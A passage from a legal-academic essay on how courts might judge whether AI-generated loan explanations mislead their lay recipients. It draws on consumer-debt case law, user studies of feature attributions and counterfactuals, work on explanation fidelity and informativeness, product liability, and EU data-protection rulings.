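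*Jeffrey Lox v. CDA Limited* (2012), also from the Seventh Circuit, sorts letters into three categories: plainly not misleading, plainly misleading, and those in between, where the claimant needs outside evidence. In a case about settlement offers, the Seventh Circuit (2010) explained why such evidence is needed, repeating an earlier admission that it could see a potential for deception but could not tell how many unsophisticated readers the offers would deceive. A claimant without such evidence can lose before trial, as a cell phone customer did in a case summarised by the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin (2020). Some other federal appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit on the west coast, treat the issue as a question of law. The judge then decides it alone, which creates a risk that the imagined reader will resemble the judge.

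### How surveys fail in court

A judge may keep a badly designed survey from the jury. In the Seventh Circuit's *Charlotte Muha v. Encore Receivable Management* (2009), a collector had told about 7,000 debtors by letter that their original agreement with the credit card company "has been revoked". The debtors had hired a competent researcher, but their lawyer drafted the survey questions. The interviewers paraphrased the letter over the telephone instead of showing it to people. They also asked people to choose from a list of meanings that left out the collector's reading, that the debtors could no longer use their cards. Judge Posner agreed with the trial judge that the survey was inadmissible.

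The survey also lacked a control group, meaning similar people who answer the same questions about a version without the disputed wording. Some readers misunderstand any letter about a debt, so a raw percentage does not show what the wording did. The useful figure is the difference:

effect of the wording = share who misread the disputed version − share who misread the control version

For the bank's letter, the control could be the rewritten version, which tells the applicant that she could be refused again. Suppose that 30% of readers of the original think approval is certain at $14,000, and 12% of readers of the rewritten letter do. The original wording would then account for the difference of 18 percentage points. With 200 readers in each group, the margin of error would be about eight points, so the true effect would probably lie between 10 and 26 points. The 12% error rate for the rewritten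 letter may be due more to the readers than to the bank.

Lawyers also attack surveys for asking the wrong people. The survey in *Muha* used a random sample, although the law mainly protects unsophisticated consumers. Posner thought this did the collector no harm, since sophisticated respondents would only make its letter look clearer. A bank should expect the same argument about its own surveys. If it tests a letter on university graduates and finds few misreadings, an applicant could reply that the graduates were not the people the bank refused.

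*Muha* also shows that a claim can survive the loss of its survey evidence. The Seventh Circuit sent the case back because the sentence about the revoked agreement was neither clearly misleading nor clearly harmless, and the collector had not explained why it included the sentence. Posner wrote that a responsible survey is ordinarily the best evidence in doubtful cases, but that representative recipients can also testify that they were misled.

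### Jurors who share the mistake

The judges in *Chuway* noticed that they were confused. But a reader who takes the bank's letter as a promise of a loan finds it perfectly clear, and jurors who make the same mistake would see nothing wrong with it until someone told them what it left out. The resemblance between jurors and recipients, which Vratil treated as a reason to trust the jury, is therefore a drawback when a text creates a false belief rather than confusion.

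A jury is also a small sample. If 30% of people misread the letter, nearly every jury of 12 drawn at random from the public would include somebody who misread it. A judge sitting alone would have a 70% chance of reading it correctly and might not see the problem. If only 10% misread it, about 28% of juries would include nobody who did (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). That 10% could still be a significant minority: hundreds of people, if the bank sends thousands of letters.

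A technical expert has to tell the jurors what the explanation supports. The engineers in *Roman* did something comparable when they took the same overnight bus route with the same model of phone strapped to one engineer's chest under a camisole, and found that the phone never got hotter than 35.5°C. Caproni admitted the results although Roman's own phone was no longer available, and left the jury to weigh the differences. An expert on the bank's model could enter an age of 34, an income of $55,000 and a balance of $14,000, and report whether the model approves the loan. This is quicker and more exact than the bus trip, but it requires access to the model. A retrained version would be a poor substitute for the version used to refuse her loan, because it might give a different result for the same plan.

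Some technical questions about an explanation have no such clear answer. Suppose the applicant claims that her balance was not the main reason for the refusal. Two experts could use two accepted methods of feature attribution and rank her inputs differently. Under the notes to Rule 702, both could testify, because the judge does not have to decide which accepted method is best. The jurors would then have to choose between the two rankings, a kind of decision they are badly equipped to make.

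Jurors who have heard the expert also can no longer read the letter as the applicant did. Once they know that the bank's advice assumes she will still be 32, the limit may seem obvious, and they may blame her for missing it. Jurors would be in this position under the FEMA trailer orders, because there they hear the technical witnesses and then judge the warnings without evidence about ordinary readers. A survey avoids the problem if people answer it before anyone explains the letter to them. The court can then compare their conclusions with what the technical expert says the letter supports, as Chin did with the mouthwash.

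Dividing the work this way makes the reasonable recipient test much more definite. It replaces a general impression of clarity with two factual questions: what recipients conclude, and whether the explanation supports that conclusion. A bank can investigate both before it sends the letter. But someone still has to choose which conclusions to ask about, and a survey with only fixed answers can miss a mistake its designer did not think of. Posner's "significant fraction" of readers also has no fixed threshold, so two juries given the same survey could disagree about whether 18 points is too many.

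Cost is a more practical obstacle. It makes little sense to pay for a survey, a technical expert and access to the model in a claim for a lost chance worth $2,000, so this evidence is more likely to appear when a regulator acts or thousands of recipients sue together, as in *Muha*. The bank can more easily afford a survey because it can spread the cost over every letter it sends. Its survey may also carry more weight. Under the notes to Rule 702, one sign of a reliable expert opinion is that it grew out of research done independently of the lawsuit. A survey the bank ran before sending the letter would have that advantage over one the applicant commissioned after her second refusal.

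## What lay people conclude from AI explanations

A survey for a lawsuit tests one disputed text, but researchers have also tested common formats of AI explanation by asking people without technical training what they conclude from them. In the most useful of these experiments, Xuan and colleagues compared three formats, using an application to raise a credit card limit. Unlike most studies, theirs checked whether readers notice what an explanation leaves open, as well as whether they understand what it contains.

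### Nine people read about Alex

Xuan and colleagues trained a small neural network on a public set of credit records to score applicants using six factors. They interviewed nine people who had once applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. Each person saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves, one at a time, for an applicant called Alex who had scored 31. The interviewers asked four questions, including which factors had mattered most and what Alex could change to reach 50. No single explanation could answer all four.

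All nine people correctly read the information that each explanation did contain. When it could not answer a question, they rarely said so. They made an assumption about how the explanation worked and used it to work out an answer:

- Four people took a negative score in the feature attribution as a sign that Alex should raise that factor. One of them reasoned that "their values were low and we need to increase them". But a factor can also count against an applicant because its value is too high.
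- Seven people assumed that the factors Alex had to change in the counterfactual were the ones that had mattered most to the original score.
- All nine ranked the factors by the shape of their ICE curves. One of them picked the on-time payment rate because it had "the steepest curve". A steep curve shows that a different payment rate would move the score a lot. If Alex's rate is typical, though, it may explain very little of why Alex scored below the average applicant.

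All nine also expected the same curves to hold for other applicants.

The result for counterfactuals is the closest evidence on the bank's letter, because a reader who takes her low balance as the main reason for the refusal is making the same mistake as seven of the nine participants. It is weak evidence of how common the mistake is, because Xuan and colleagues recruited the participants through flyers on social media, and even with a random sample of nine, the true share of the public who make the mistake could be anywhere between about 40% and 97%.

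More information did not reliably help. The researchers next showed people all three explanations on one screen, and together these contained every answer. People tended to choose the explanation they found most intuitive and use it for every question. They took another explanation as confirmation if it seemed to agree, and some ignored it if it didn't. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable additional explanation often failed to correct the first mistake too, because it never told people that their earlier conclusion was unsupported. One participant read a feature attribution and still regarded the factors in the counterfactual as the important ones. A bank therefore can't rely on a second chart to correct a misreading.

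Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", by analogy with a term from software development. An explanation is leaky when readers can't tell what follows from it without knowing how it was produced.

### What 316 people recognised

The researchers then built a chatbot that corrects the user's mistake before answering the question. If a user looking at an ICE curve asks which factor is most important, the chatbot explains why the curve does not show this, then presents a feature attribution that does. The design follows research on teaching, which has found that people give up a misconception more readily when someone names it, explains what is wrong with it and supplies the right answer.

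They tested it online with 316 people in six groups. Three groups saw feature attributions and three saw ICE curves. In each set of three, one group got only the explanation and a short note on what it communicates. Another could also question a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, and the last had the full chatbot, which also added a second, suitable explanation. The chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice applicants.

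Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The explanation could settle four of these questions. For the other six, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". People answered those six correctly at these rates:

| What readers had | Feature attribution | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation alone | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| The explanation and its limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
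| The explanation, its limits and a second explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

On the questions that a feature attribution could settle, people who had only the explanation scored 67.6%, so they could mostly read the chart. They were much worse at noticing where it stopped. On a question with three possible answers, such as "higher", "lower" and "cannot tell", someone guessing at random would be right a third of the time, and both groups without a chatbot did worse than that. (The paper also reports overall scores, but those for feature attribution do not follow from a test with four questions of one kind and six of the other, so the separate figures are safer.)

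The chatbot groups had some advantages that a better letter would not give its readers. They spent five or six minutes longer on the study, and they may have learned that "cannot tell" was often the expected answer. If they had learned only that, they would have overused it on the questions that did have an answer and scored lower on them. With the full chatbot, scores on those questions rose by about 13 percentage points for both formats, so people do seem to have understood the explanations better.

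Real readers do seem to ask questions like these six, so the questions were probably not traps. In the chatbot logs, about 78% of queries concerned something the explanation could not settle, though this figure is rough because Xuan and colleagues used a language model to sort the queries. For feature attributions, the most common such question was what the applicant could change, which is also what the bank's applicant wants to know.

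### Unsupported conclusions that are true

The study scored whether the explanation supported a conclusion, not whether the conclusion was true. Suppose a reader sees that her low income counted against her and concludes that earning more would help. The feature attribution does not establish that, but with most credit models she would be right. So the first row of the table does not show that feature attributions deceived people 71% of the time.

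Whether a conclusion is true matters for a legal test, because a bank does little harm if it lets a customer reach a true conclusion on thin grounds. Similarly, the FTC's rule on advertisements with two reasonable meanings applies only if one of them is false. But the customer can't tell which of her thinly supported conclusions are true, while the bank can, because it has the model. The out-of-scope rate is best understood as a measure of how much people rely on luck to reach true conclusions.

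None of the experiments tested whether readers would forget that the applicant's age will change, which is the mistake that would make her lose two years. Xuan and colleagues asked what would happen if one factor rose "while other factors stayed the same". We therefore don't know how many readers would make this mistake, and the figure of 30 in every 100 who see a promise in her letter is still invented.

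### Understanding, relying, liking and accepting

Xuan and colleagues found that people's ratings of an explanation were a poor guide to how well they understood it, although ratings would be much cheaper to collect than evidence of understanding. With the full chatbot, people recognised the explanation's limits more than twice as often, but they did not rate it significantly easier to understand. People who heard only about the limits of a feature attribution understood it better than people who saw it alone, but they rated it as less detailed. If a bank chose between those two versions by customer ratings, it could pick the one that people misread more often.

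Reliance is also easy to mistake for understanding. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with a model's help. The researchers compared feature attributions, ordinary "point" counterfactuals, which give one set of changed values, and interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each input. From an interval counterfactual, the bank's applicant might learn that the model would approve anyone aged 32 to 35 with an income of $50,000 to $56,000 and a balance of $14,000 to $18,000. Her plan fits inside those ranges, so this explanation would answer her question.

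Several earlier studies had found that point counterfactuals help people understand a model, though others had not. In the study by Röber and colleagues, people who saw intervals estimated prices significantly better than people who saw no explanation, but people who saw point counterfactuals did not. The difference between intervals and the other explanations was not statistically significant, and point counterfactuals only fairly narrowly missed the usual significance threshold when compared with no explanation (p = 0.079), yet Röber and colleagues present the result as clear proof that intervals are superior.

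A more basic problem is that people could do well in the experiment without understanding the model. They gave their estimates after seeing the model's prediction, which was generally more accurate than their own, so they could have copied it. When they later had to predict the model's estimates for other houses, no group did better than the one without explanations. But when they could choose between the model's estimate and their own, the interval group chose the model's significantly more often than the group without explanations. The simplest reading is that intervals made people trust the model more. That may be sensible if the model is good, but it does not show that they knew how it worked.

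People's preference for an explanation is even weaker evidence that they understand it. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, Aryal and Keane (2026) studied "even if" explanations, such as "Even if you asked for a $10k loan, you would still be refused". Fifteen people each looked at 32 loan decisions and picked which of two explanations they thought was more useful for the customer. One gave only an "even if" sentence, and the other also named a factor that explained the result, such as the customer's credit score. They picked the explanation with the added factor 69% of the time for approved loans and 80% for refused ones. In a second study, another 15 people mostly preferred "even if" statements that described a larger change.

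Most people would probably also prefer a reason to a bare fact. But Aryal and Keane never asked what anyone understood either version to mean, and their participants were choosing for someone else. A sentence that names the credit score might also lead a reader to think the score was the main cause, as seven of the nine people did with the counterfactual about Alex.

Courts should worry most about how explanations affect people's acceptance of decisions. According to *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with the help of AI. Some were told how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence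 that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation.

The release presents this as good news for courts, and it may be, since people who understand why they lost have less reason to appeal. But it reports no test of whether anybody understood the explanations, and it attributes 61–72% of the effect on trust to people feeling respected by the court. A courteous explanation of a wrong decision might reduce appeals just as much. Under the definition of materiality for AI decisions, an explanation should help its recipient decide whether to contest the result, so a fall in appeals counts in the explanation's favour only if the people who decided not to appeal had weak cases.

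Other work suggests that perceptions of fairness depend on more than understanding. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people considered AI judges less fair than human ones. Both a hearing and a more interpretable decision narrowed the gap. In Pfeuffer's online experiment with 929 people, the strongest single predictor of whether people found an AI's decision fair, trusted it and accepted it was whether the decision went their way. The number of complaints a bank receives about its letters is therefore a poor measure of how well people understood them, because it is likely to depend largely on who got a loan.

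### The ideal reader and the actual one

With these results, we can apply both versions of the reasonable recipient, the one who understands what readers should understand and the one who understands what readers tend to understand. We assume that the unsupported conclusions in Xuan and colleagues' test were also false and would have mattered to the applicant.

An ideal careful reader draws no conclusion that the explanation leaves open. She would answer "cannot tell" all six times, so the feature attribution would pass even without a statement of its limits. It would fail if judged by how most actual readers answered. The 28.7% is a share of answers, not of people, so it could come from a few people who got everything right or from many who got one or two right. Still, at most 43% of readers can have recognised four or more of the six, because a larger share would have pushed the average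 above 28.7%. At least 57% therefore missed three or more, as did at least 75% for ICE curves.

A similar calculation works for the FTC's question about a significant minority. The share of people who made at least one mistake cannot be smaller than the share of wrong answers. Even with the full chatbot, then, at least 34% of those who saw feature attributions and 39% of those who saw ICE curves drew some unsupported conclusion. The verdicts would be roughly these:

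| Whose reading counts | Feature attribution alone | With its limits and a second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An ideal careful reader | Pass | Pass |
| The typical reader | Fail | Probably pass |
| A significant minority | Fail | Probably fail |

The bottom right verdict is the least certain because a lawsuit usually concerns one particular misreading. A third of readers may have made some mistake, but fewer may have made that one. The bottom row also shows how strict a standard based on a minority of readers can be, since the bank would fail even with the best explanation the researchers produced.

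A provider would naturally argue that the top row should decide the matter, and that people who read things into a chart are themselves to blame. This argument has some force for feature attributions, because the chart lists only what each factor contributed to the present score, not what would happen if a factor changed, and a careful lay reader could notice that. But care alone would not tell her why the steepness of an ICE curve differs from the importance of a factor. She would also have to know how each is calculated. Xuan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which data scientists misused explanation tools or expected feature attributions to provide something they did not. It would be odd to call a reader who never makes such mistakes a lay person, because avoiding them takes more than care.

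The choice between the two versions matters less for ICE curves than the table suggests. A court that asked what a lay person ought to understand, and assumed she had no technical knowledge, could find the curves inadequate without consulting any surveys. For feature attributions, the choice decides the outcome, and the better argument favors the version based on what actual readers understand, because the provider can correct the mistake with less effort than thousands of readers would need to avoid it.

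Half of the answers were still wrong after readers were told the limits. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a person who learns that a chart cannot show her what to change still wants to know. The errors fell further once the chatbot gave an explanation that could show this. The provider could argue that it corrected the mistake by stating the limits, and that the remaining errors are the readers' own fault. Xuan and colleagues' reason is more plausible than carelessness, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random and there is no reason to think that one group was less careful.

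For the bank's letter, this means putting the correction and the missing answer together:

> The $14,000 figure shows one change that would have led us to approve your loan. It does not show what counted most against you. We list the main reasons below.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) objects that explanations for lay people have to come with instructions for use, which add "another layer of bias". Any such note does steer the reader in a direction the bank chooses, but the groups without a chatbot were barely steered and did worst. A stronger objection is that participants in the experiment learned the limits from a chatbot rather than a letter. The chatbot told them about a limit when their question made it relevant. Xuan and colleagues advise against listing every limit in advance, because readers would then have to work out which ones mattered. The bank has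 to write its letter before the reader asks anything, so it has to guess what the question will be.

### Paid participants and real applicants

Participants in the online test of credit explanations read about somebody else's application. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and earned $6.10 for about 15 minutes. They had to use a desktop computer and have had at least 95% of their earlier tasks approved. Xuan and colleagues excluded people who failed two attention checks. They also asked everybody ten questions about the explanation, which gave participants more help in reading closely than a bank's letter does. This all suggests that real applicants would do worse, particularly those who read the letter quickly on a phone.

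A real applicant has some advantages over the participants, because she knows her own finances, has days to think and can call the bank. She also cares about the result, which could make her read more carefully but could equally make her mistake a possible approval for a definite one. That effect can't be measured in an experiment where nobody wants the loan. Four in five participants were less than moderately familiar with applying for a higher credit limit, so they may represent first-time applicants fairly well but experienced borrowers badly.

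The same doubt applies to the other experiments. Röber and colleagues' participants were not selling a house, and the people in the Dublin study had not lost a case. Evidence from real decisions is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review covering the UK justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes affect the people whose own matters go through them.

These problems should affect comparisons between groups less than they affect the percentages. If paid study participants with time to spare misread a feature attribution less often once they know its limits, people refused a loan probably will too, though perhaps by a different margin. A bank can use that comparison to choose between two letters, but a court deciding whether a significant minority of the bank's own customers misread the letter they got needs the percentage itself, which nobody has measured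 among people who were refused a loan.

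## Explanations that are understood but misdescribe the model

Even if every refused applicant understood the bank's letter, the letter could be wrong about the model. A comprehension test compares readers' conclusions with the text, so the people who run it don't need to examine the model.

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. It can be low when the explanation comes from an approximation. The popular method LIME builds a simpler model that approximates the complex one around a single case, then explains the simpler model. If the simpler model approves applicants with a balance of $14,000 but the real model requires $16,000, the bank will wrongly tell applicants that $14,000 is enough, and they will be misled even if they understand the explanation correctly.

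The bank can catch that error by entering $14,000 into the real model before sending the letter. Advice that is correct at the time but fails later is harder to catch.

### Three assumptions behind a savings plan

The refused applicant is 32 and plans to raise her balance from $4,000 to the suggested $14,000 by the time she is 34. Günther and colleagues identify three assumptions that a reader like her makes about a counterfactual. In the formulas below, x₀ is the applicant as she is now, x′ is the same applicant with $14,000, f(x) is the model's score, and t is the score needed for approval.

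1. Monotonicity means that more of the suggested change also works. If $14,000 is enough, so is $20,000. In symbols, f(x′ + λeⱼ) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0, where eⱼ marks the input that grows and λ is the extra amount.
2. Stability of the counterfactual means that the advice still works if other facts shift. There are lower limits l and upper limits u on the inputs, with l < x′ < u, such that f(x) ≥ t for every x between them.
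3. Stability around the input means that similar applicants get similar advice. There are limits l < x₀ < u such that f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x′ − x₀)) for every x between them. The model refuses everyone in this group now, and would approve each of them after the same change.

The bank's letter would be accurate under the following invented rule. The model ignores income and approves applicants under 33 who have more than $13,000, but applicants aged 33 or older need more than $30,000. The bank rounds the lower figure up and advises $14,000.

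If a relative gave the applicant $10,000 today, she would get the loan. If she saves $5,000 a year instead, she will have $9,000 at 33 and $14,000 at 34, and the model will refuse her again. At that rate she won't pass $30,000 until she is 38.

All three assumptions hold under this rule, but only within limits. While she is 32, any larger balance also works. The counterfactual is stable for anyone under 33 with more than $13,000, whatever their income. An extra $10,000 also works for other applicants under 33 who start with between $3,000 and $13,000. Once she turns 33, she falls outside both groups. She could answer every question about the letter correctly, and even know that it holds her other details fixed, yet be unable to tell that turning 33 matters and a pay rise does not.

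Günther and colleagues accept that a bank is unlikely to use a very erratic model, but an applicant can't take this for granted. In one of their examples, they trained a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, on German credit records. It produced the advice to open a savings account and deposit 100 marks. This advice was sure to work only if the applicant did not also open a checking account, a condition few readers would guess.

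### What an explanation rules out

Fidelity alone is too weak a requirement. "The model refused you because your score was too low" is perfectly faithful to the model but useless. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter condition, informativeness, based on how much an explanation narrows down the models that the bank might be using.

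Let F be all the models the bank could have, f the real one, and g any candidate. Expl(g, x₀) is the explanation that g would produce for the applicant. Before she gets an explanation, she can rule out only the models that would have given her a different score. Afterwards she can also rule out those that would have produced a different explanation:

F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

F_explain = {g in F_predict : Expl(g, x₀) = Expl(f, x₀)}

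The explanation is informative if the second set is less complex than the first:

Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict)

Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how flexible a set of models is. To calculate it, we take *n* random people and toss a coin for each, where heads means a high score and tails a low one. We then find the model in the set that best matches the tosses, and average how well it matches over many repetitions. If the models still possible after the explanation can match the tosses as well as the original set could, they could still treat other people in almost any way.

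By this measure, an ordinary counterfactual is uninformative if the model could be any continuous function or a decision tree of any depth. A model that flexible can approve the one point named in the letter and give any result elsewhere. In the later paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues proved that a counterfactual becomes informative when it comes with a region in which either kind of stability holds, but monotonicity alone is not enough.

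An "uninformative" letter can still help the applicant. If a relative gives her $10,000, she can reach exactly the point the letter describes. "Informative" advice may help her little, because the size of the region matters more to her than its existence. Under the invented rule, the advice would be informative if the bank stated the advice's limits, even if those limits allowed for only one more dollar and one more day.

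How much this result matters in practice depends on which models banks use. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* reports that banks tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough. For decision trees of limited depth, counterfactuals and SHAP values can both be informative without any extra guarantee. But the applicant benefits only if she knows the bank's model is simple, so the bank would have to tell her.

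### Why a feature attribution can say so little

A feature attribution such as SHAP seems harder to manipulate than a counterfactual because it uses many of the model's scores. To calculate how much each of the applicant's inputs contributed to her score, the software keeps some of them, replaces the others with other people's values, and averages the resulting scores. It therefore uses only the scores of real or hypothetical people who share at least one exact value with her, plus the average score for everyone.

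Under her plan she would be 34, with an income of $55,000 and a balance of $14,000, all different from her present values. A sufficiently flexible model could produce the same feature attribution today whether it would approve or refuse her plan. (Changing the score for her plan could move the overall average slightly, but the model could offset that elsewhere.) Günther and colleagues (2025) used this reasoning to prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The proof already assumes that the provider is honest and that the software calculates every value exactly, so more honesty or better software would not solve the problem.

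*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion by proving that, for models as flexible as neural networks, SHAP and related methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, including what a person could change to get another result. It also finds that running the model repeatedly on the cases of interest can work better than a complex attribution method. For the applicant, this means running the model with her planned changes to see the result.

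A chart of many people's SHAP values can also mislead. Günther and colleagues trained a model to predict heart disease and plotted how much age contributed to the prediction for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The contribution rose with age, so a doctor would probably conclude that the model predicts higher risk for older patients. When the researchers changed only this patient's age, the predicted risk fell.

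This can happen because the contributions of other inputs may also change with age. If ten more years raise the contribution of age by 0.1 but lower the contribution of chest pain during exercise by 0.2, the total falls by 0.1. The chart is reliable for additive models, which have the form

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

so that each input has its own separate effect. Günther and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect this of a whole model, though it may be roughly true among similar patients.

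### The duty to know one's product

Product liability law gives manufacturers little room for the excuse a bank might offer, that its model is too complicated for anyone to describe fully. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an insulation worker with a lung disease sued several makers of asbestos products. According to the opinion on Justia, the federal appeals court held each manufacturer to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". A manufacturer has to keep up with the science and test its product, with effort in proportion to the danger. None of these companies had tested how its product affected insulation workers, although an expert witness counted dozens of articles on asbestos and its effects published before 1935. The court also refused to let the companies leave the warning to the contractors who employed the workers.

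By analogy, the bank would have to know how its advice can fail, and it can learn a lot about this without understanding the whole model. To find the invented age limit, it could test every combination of six ages, 11 incomes and seven balances. A computer can run these 462 test applications in moments.

Such checks become impractical as the number of inputs grows. Xuan and colleagues used credit records with 23 inputs, which they cut to six for their study. Trying every combination of five values for each of the six inputs takes 15,625 runs, but doing the same for all 23 takes about 12 quadrillion. Even then, the bank could miss an exception that lies between two of the values. It can check the plans that applicants are likely to make, but it usually can't rule out exceptions across a whole region this way.

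The comparison with asbestos has limits. A bad loan letter causes financial loss rather than death, so a duty proportionate to the danger would require less testing. A bank that buys its model is also not the manufacturer, although it did write the letter. Even with these differences, the bank should still run a few hundred test applications.

Manufacturers are not always liable for harms they could not have known about. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), another asbestos case, the California Supreme Court let the defendant use evidence about the state of the art to show that it did not know of the harm, according to Casebriefs' *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglass Corp*. A bank could offer a similar defence for an exception that no practical test would have revealed, but the defence would fail for an age limit that the bank could have found by changing one number.

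### Half-truths

Misrepresentation law starts with what the bank wrote. In *Kraft v. Lowe* (vLex), a buyer asked about a house's plumbing and the seller said it was all right. The plumbing worked, but the seller knew it was not connected to the public sewer. The court held that this evidence, if believed, would support a finding of deceit. A bank that knows about the age limit and advises a 32-year-old to save $10,000 is in much the same position.

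In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished half-truths, which are accurate as far as they go but leave out "critical qualifying information", from pure omissions, where the speaker says nothing. The company stored fuel oil and had not discussed a coming limit on sulphur that threatened its business. The Court ruled unanimously that silence alone does not breach the securities fraud rule the investors had relied on. The ruling does not cover loan letters, but the distinction suits them. The bank's advice about $14,000 is a half-truth because it leaves out the age limit, while a bare refusal would be a pure omission.

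The rule in *Kraft* covers speakers who know or believe that their words are misleading. A bank that never checked what happens at 33 does not know this. LibreTexts' *Misrepresentation*, a textbook chapter, calls an intentional false statement fraudulent and an unintentional one either negligent or innocent. Biggs (2011) argues that, under New Zealand law, leaving out a qualification makes a half-true statement objectively false, whether the omission was innocent or fraudulent.

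Biggs's view fits explanations well, because the applicant loses the same two years whatever the bank knew. But it concerns negotiations that lead to a contract, and the bank refused her one. She would probably have to show that the bank was negligent, which again depends on how much testing it should have done.

These rules therefore cover limits that the bank knew about or could have found at reasonable cost, but not an exception that nobody could have found. If a bank can't tell which cases its advice applies to, it should say so in the letter or use a model whose limits it can find.

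### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that providers send explanation cards, which add to an explanation what the recipient may and may not conclude from it. The provider first works out the limits from the model, then puts them into ordinary language. Software can fill the results into a template, so nobody has to write each card by hand. Under the invented rule, the applicant's card could read:

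> We would have approved your loan if your balance had been $14,000. A higher balance would also be enough, whatever you earn, until you turn 33. From then on, you would need more than $30,000.

A general warning that the bank might refuse her again would make her cautious. This card lets her choose between raising the money within a year, applying elsewhere and giving up the plan.

The bank can write such a precise card because the rule is simple. Günther and colleagues' loan card comes from a decision tree, in which each question on the way to an approval sets a limit on some input. Together, these limits form the region in which the advice holds. A bank with a neural network would find this region harder to calculate. It might also find that the region is too small to be useful, and should then state that on the card.

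Nobody has shown that lay people would understand the cards. Günther and colleagues leave user tests to future work, though they cite a study that found counterfactuals with regions easier to understand. But in the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, stating the limits still left many misreadings.

An applicant could also misread the German loan card. She might see that the advice holds only if she doesn't open a checking account and conclude that the bank dislikes checking accounts. The card also lists changes in her job or number of dependants as things that may alter the decision, which is little help if she is about to change jobs. She might read that similar applicants under 26.5 get the same advice and think her age counted against her. A card about her own plan would avoid much of this, but the bank would have to ask what the plan is.

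Cards for feature attributions would be much harder for a lay person to understand. The paper's example, which is for a doctor, has a chart for each input with dots, a fitted line and a dotted band showing how far the prediction could move. Günther and colleagues acknowledge these cards are more technical and hope somebody will develop simpler ones.

Even a card that everyone understands describes only the model in use when the bank issues it. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows that trends can invalidate advice, including advice designed to withstand small changes. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) considers people who compete for a limited number of places. If many rejected candidates follow the advice and stronger newcomers also apply, some who followed it will be rejected again. The paper proposes advice that stays valid for a chosen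 period. A bank could get a similar result by promising to use the same model to judge anyone who reapplies before a stated date.

### Reasons instead of descriptions

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Łukasz Górski argues that a better description of the model is the wrong thing to give consumers. He relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how somebody reached a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). The parties to a case want facts, rules and an argument that connects them, and nobody expects the judge to publish which neurons fired.

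Górski argues that a bank should not simply answer that the computer decided, just as Polish courts that consult an expert cannot simply answer that the expert decided. A technical explanation that customers can't use satisfies the rules only on paper, and Górski calls it a "regulatory fiction".

The invented age limit partly supports this. The card above describes the limit clearly and exactly, but it doesn't explain why a 34-year-old should need more than twice as much money as a 32-year-old. If the bank has no good reason for the rule, describing it perfectly doesn't make the refusal any fairer.

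A justification can also fail when it is sensible but has nothing to do with the decision. The bank could write to the applicant that her savings are too small for a loan of this size. Most people would accept that reason, but it hides the age limit. She would save the money, be turned down again, and never learn about the rule she had most reason to challenge. The comparison with a judge is also weaker than it looks, because a higher court can overturn a judgment if the judge's written reasons are bad, but finding fault with the bank's stated reasons does not stop the model from refusing the same people.

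This danger grows if software writes the reasons. Górski suggests that large language models could turn the facts of a case and the output of explanation tools into a justification. He warns that the result may be convincing but false, and wants to add logical rules written by experts. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) supports this warning with tests of the counterfactuals that language models gave for their own decisions. The models tended to offer changes that were enough to alter the decision but much larger than needed, as if a bank told the applicant that she would have got the loan with a million dollars. There was a trade-off between giving a small change and giving one that would alter the decision. Prompting the models to predict their own behaviour first did not significantly help.

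A justification is trustworthy if the bank is bound by it. If a loan officer decides for the stated reasons and can overrule the score, those reasons are the real basis of the decision. A bank could also promise to approve anyone who later meets the conditions in its letter. If the bank isn't bound in either way, it has to check its stated reasons against the model. For example, if it cites an applicant's low savings, it can enter a higher figure and see whether the model then approves her, and whether it would still approve her when she is a year older.

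## What the law on automated decisions already requires

In the European Union and the United States, a bank that uses a model to refuse a loan must already give the applicant an explanation, whether or not she could win a negligence claim. Some of the laws that require this say how understandable the explanation must be to the recipient, which brings in something like the reasonable recipient. Others list what the explanation must contain, and a few do both. The bank's letter about the $14,000 would satisfy some of these laws and probably violate others.

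### A €10 phone contract

The main European ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) rated her as not creditworthy.

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15(1)(h) gives people who face a fully automated decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *SCHUFA* (2023), the CJEU had already held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it.

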